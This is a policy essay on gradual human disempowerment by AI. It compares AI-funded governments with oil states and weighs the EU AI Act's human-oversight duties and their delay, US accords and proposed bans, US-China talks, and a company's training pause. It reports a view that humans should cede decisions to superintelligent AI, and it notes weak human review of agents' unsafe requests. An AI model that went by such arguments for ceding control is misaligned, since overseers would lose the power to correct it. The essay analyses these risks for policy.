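### Governments that don't need their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument against relying on politics to reverse the trend is that AI would change government too. Companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Governments would also have less reason to listen to everyone else. Historically, they have needed citizens to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, which encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights.

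Suppose a government gets $80 of every $100 it spends from taxes on people's work. If half the population stops working in protest, the government loses $40. If AI companies pay most of the taxes and people's work brings in only $10, the same protest would cost it $5.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue. Such a state needs little tax from its citizens and can use the oil money to keep the army and the elite loyal. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this. They followed countries over long periods and found that growing dependence on oil and minerals didn't generally make them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied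 in 2014 that the harm appeared only from about 1980, once governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies.

Norway is the best-known exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. This is encouraging for today's democracies, which would also have elections, courts and newspapers in place before the AI money arrived. But the Norwegian state still needs its citizens, who do the work and pay for most of the government through ordinary taxes. Even authoritarian oil states need some of their people. In 1978, striking oil workers shut down most of Iran's production and helped bring down the Shah. If agents ran a state's main industry, workers could not shut it down by striking, so in this respect the comparison with oil understates the danger.

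The comparison with oil states may also mislead because an AI company can threaten to build its next data centre in another country, while an oil field can't be moved. A government that depended on such companies might have to listen to them more than an oil state listens to anyone, so both the government and its citizens could lose power.

Redistribution doesn't fully solve the problem, because people who live on payments from the state depend on the state's goodwill. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The dividend is very popular and Alaskans can vote, but in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that if a basic income were people's only income, many would become "full-time activists", lobbying for more money for their own group.

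Davidson suggests making people less dependent by having the state give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, letting them spend only the returns. Someone with $200,000 earning 5% would have $10,000 a year without a new vote in every budget. A government could still tax or confiscate the money, but taking property from every household would probably provoke more opposition than trimming a payment.

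### What the public has noticed

Polls from autumn 2026 are evidence against any scenario in which nobody notices human control eroding. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026), 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys, including a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

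These poll questions were about speed and survival. A person might worry about both but not know whether their local grid could run without its software. The polls also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI. Worry hasn't stopped people from using it, since more than half of US employees now use AI at work at least occasionally.

Opinion also differs by region. Ipsos found in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while Europeans and North Americans were more nervous. If governments follow their voters, some will restrict AI and others won't, as Jedlička expects. That would be awkward for the countries with restrictions, because their companies would have to compete with unrestricted ones.

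### Europe's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design the systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them while they are in use, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Under the article's wording, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the people in charge must be able to interpret a system's output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop the system in a safe state.

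Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they now apply from December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules. If agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they will grow about 22-fold in the 16 months between the original date and the first new one.

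One reason for the delay is that the technical standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly buy time. Someone who wanted stricter oversight could criticize the changes for the same reason.

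Article 14 of the EU AI Act is aimed at effective control, because it covers understanding a system as well as having permission to stop it. But it doesn't address the consequences of stopping, so a grid company could meet every requirement and still have nobody able to run the grid after an operator pressed the stop button. Under the Act, AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component, so a program that looks for the cheapest dispatch plan might not be subject to these requirements.

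Foreign companies have limited room to undercut European ones by skipping human oversight. The law firm Cooley points out that the Act covers any company that places AI on the EU market, wherever it is based, so a foreign supplier can't win European customers by leaving out the oversight features. Power grids have no foreign rivals for their customers, so European governments can make grid companies pay for reviewers without driving them out of business. Shoe factories are more exposed, because a competitor abroad could let agents run everything and ship cheaper shoes to Europe. The Act probably wouldn't apply to the shoes, since they aren't AI systems.

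Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard oversight rules mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs, the harder companies will try to get around it. If only some countries adopt strict rules, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least control.

### Promises and proposals in Washington

The main American measure is a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for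 the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has decided what they should check.

Good auditors could give outsiders information about these companies' systems that they can't get any other way, and people can't control what they don't understand. But the reported commitments don't give the public or the auditors the power to stop anything. They also cover only companies that develop AI, not the freight brokers or power companies that use it. Developers that haven't signed can avoid the expense of complying.

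Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), Casar has since named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

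A ban would protect effective control directly, by preventing companies from building planners that people can't follow. It would do less about the slow loss of skill and equipment at companies whose current agents remained legal. It is also the easiest of these measures to undercut, because developers in other countries could keep building such planners unless their governments passed similar laws.

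An agreement with China would cover the United States' most important rival. After Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this. In 2024, the White House had published a narrower but firmer agreement between President Biden and Xi that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

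Being "involved" could mean very little. An officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved and has formal authority, but may understand no more than the volunteers who let through over half of an agent's unsafe requests. Neither country can easily check what the other's officers do, and AI may not help. Davidson describes how one country's AI might need to inspect the other AI's training data and code before trusting it to keep a promise. The second country would refuse, for fear that the inspecting AI would pass its secrets to the first.

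### What one company can do alone

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research would continue. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) and estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks that Anthropic waits.

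The six weeks may still make Anthropic's own model safer. But this forecast suggests that a company acting alone, even a leading one, can do little to slow the field. A freight broker that keeps its reviewers while its rivals dismiss theirs faces the same problem. If the leading developers paused together, the delay to the field would presumably be much closer to six weeks, and they would have less reason to fear losing customers. Each would need some assurance that the others had really stopped, which outside auditors could provide.

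### AI leaders on who should decide

The companies' leaders also disagree in public about how much control people should hand over to AI. Axios' *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, give decision-making power to superintelligent AI. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, publicly supported keeping humans in charge, though neither named Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

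Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, according to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026). He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

All three companies sell agents that take over decisions from people, so a leader's support for human control is weak evidence of how much control the customers keep. Amodei's distinction is clear enough for one car but harder to apply to a company whose cars carry half a city's passengers, or to a dispatch program that decides which districts lose power in a shortage. Each of these began as a task, and a city could hand over many such tasks without ever voting on whether AI should govern it.
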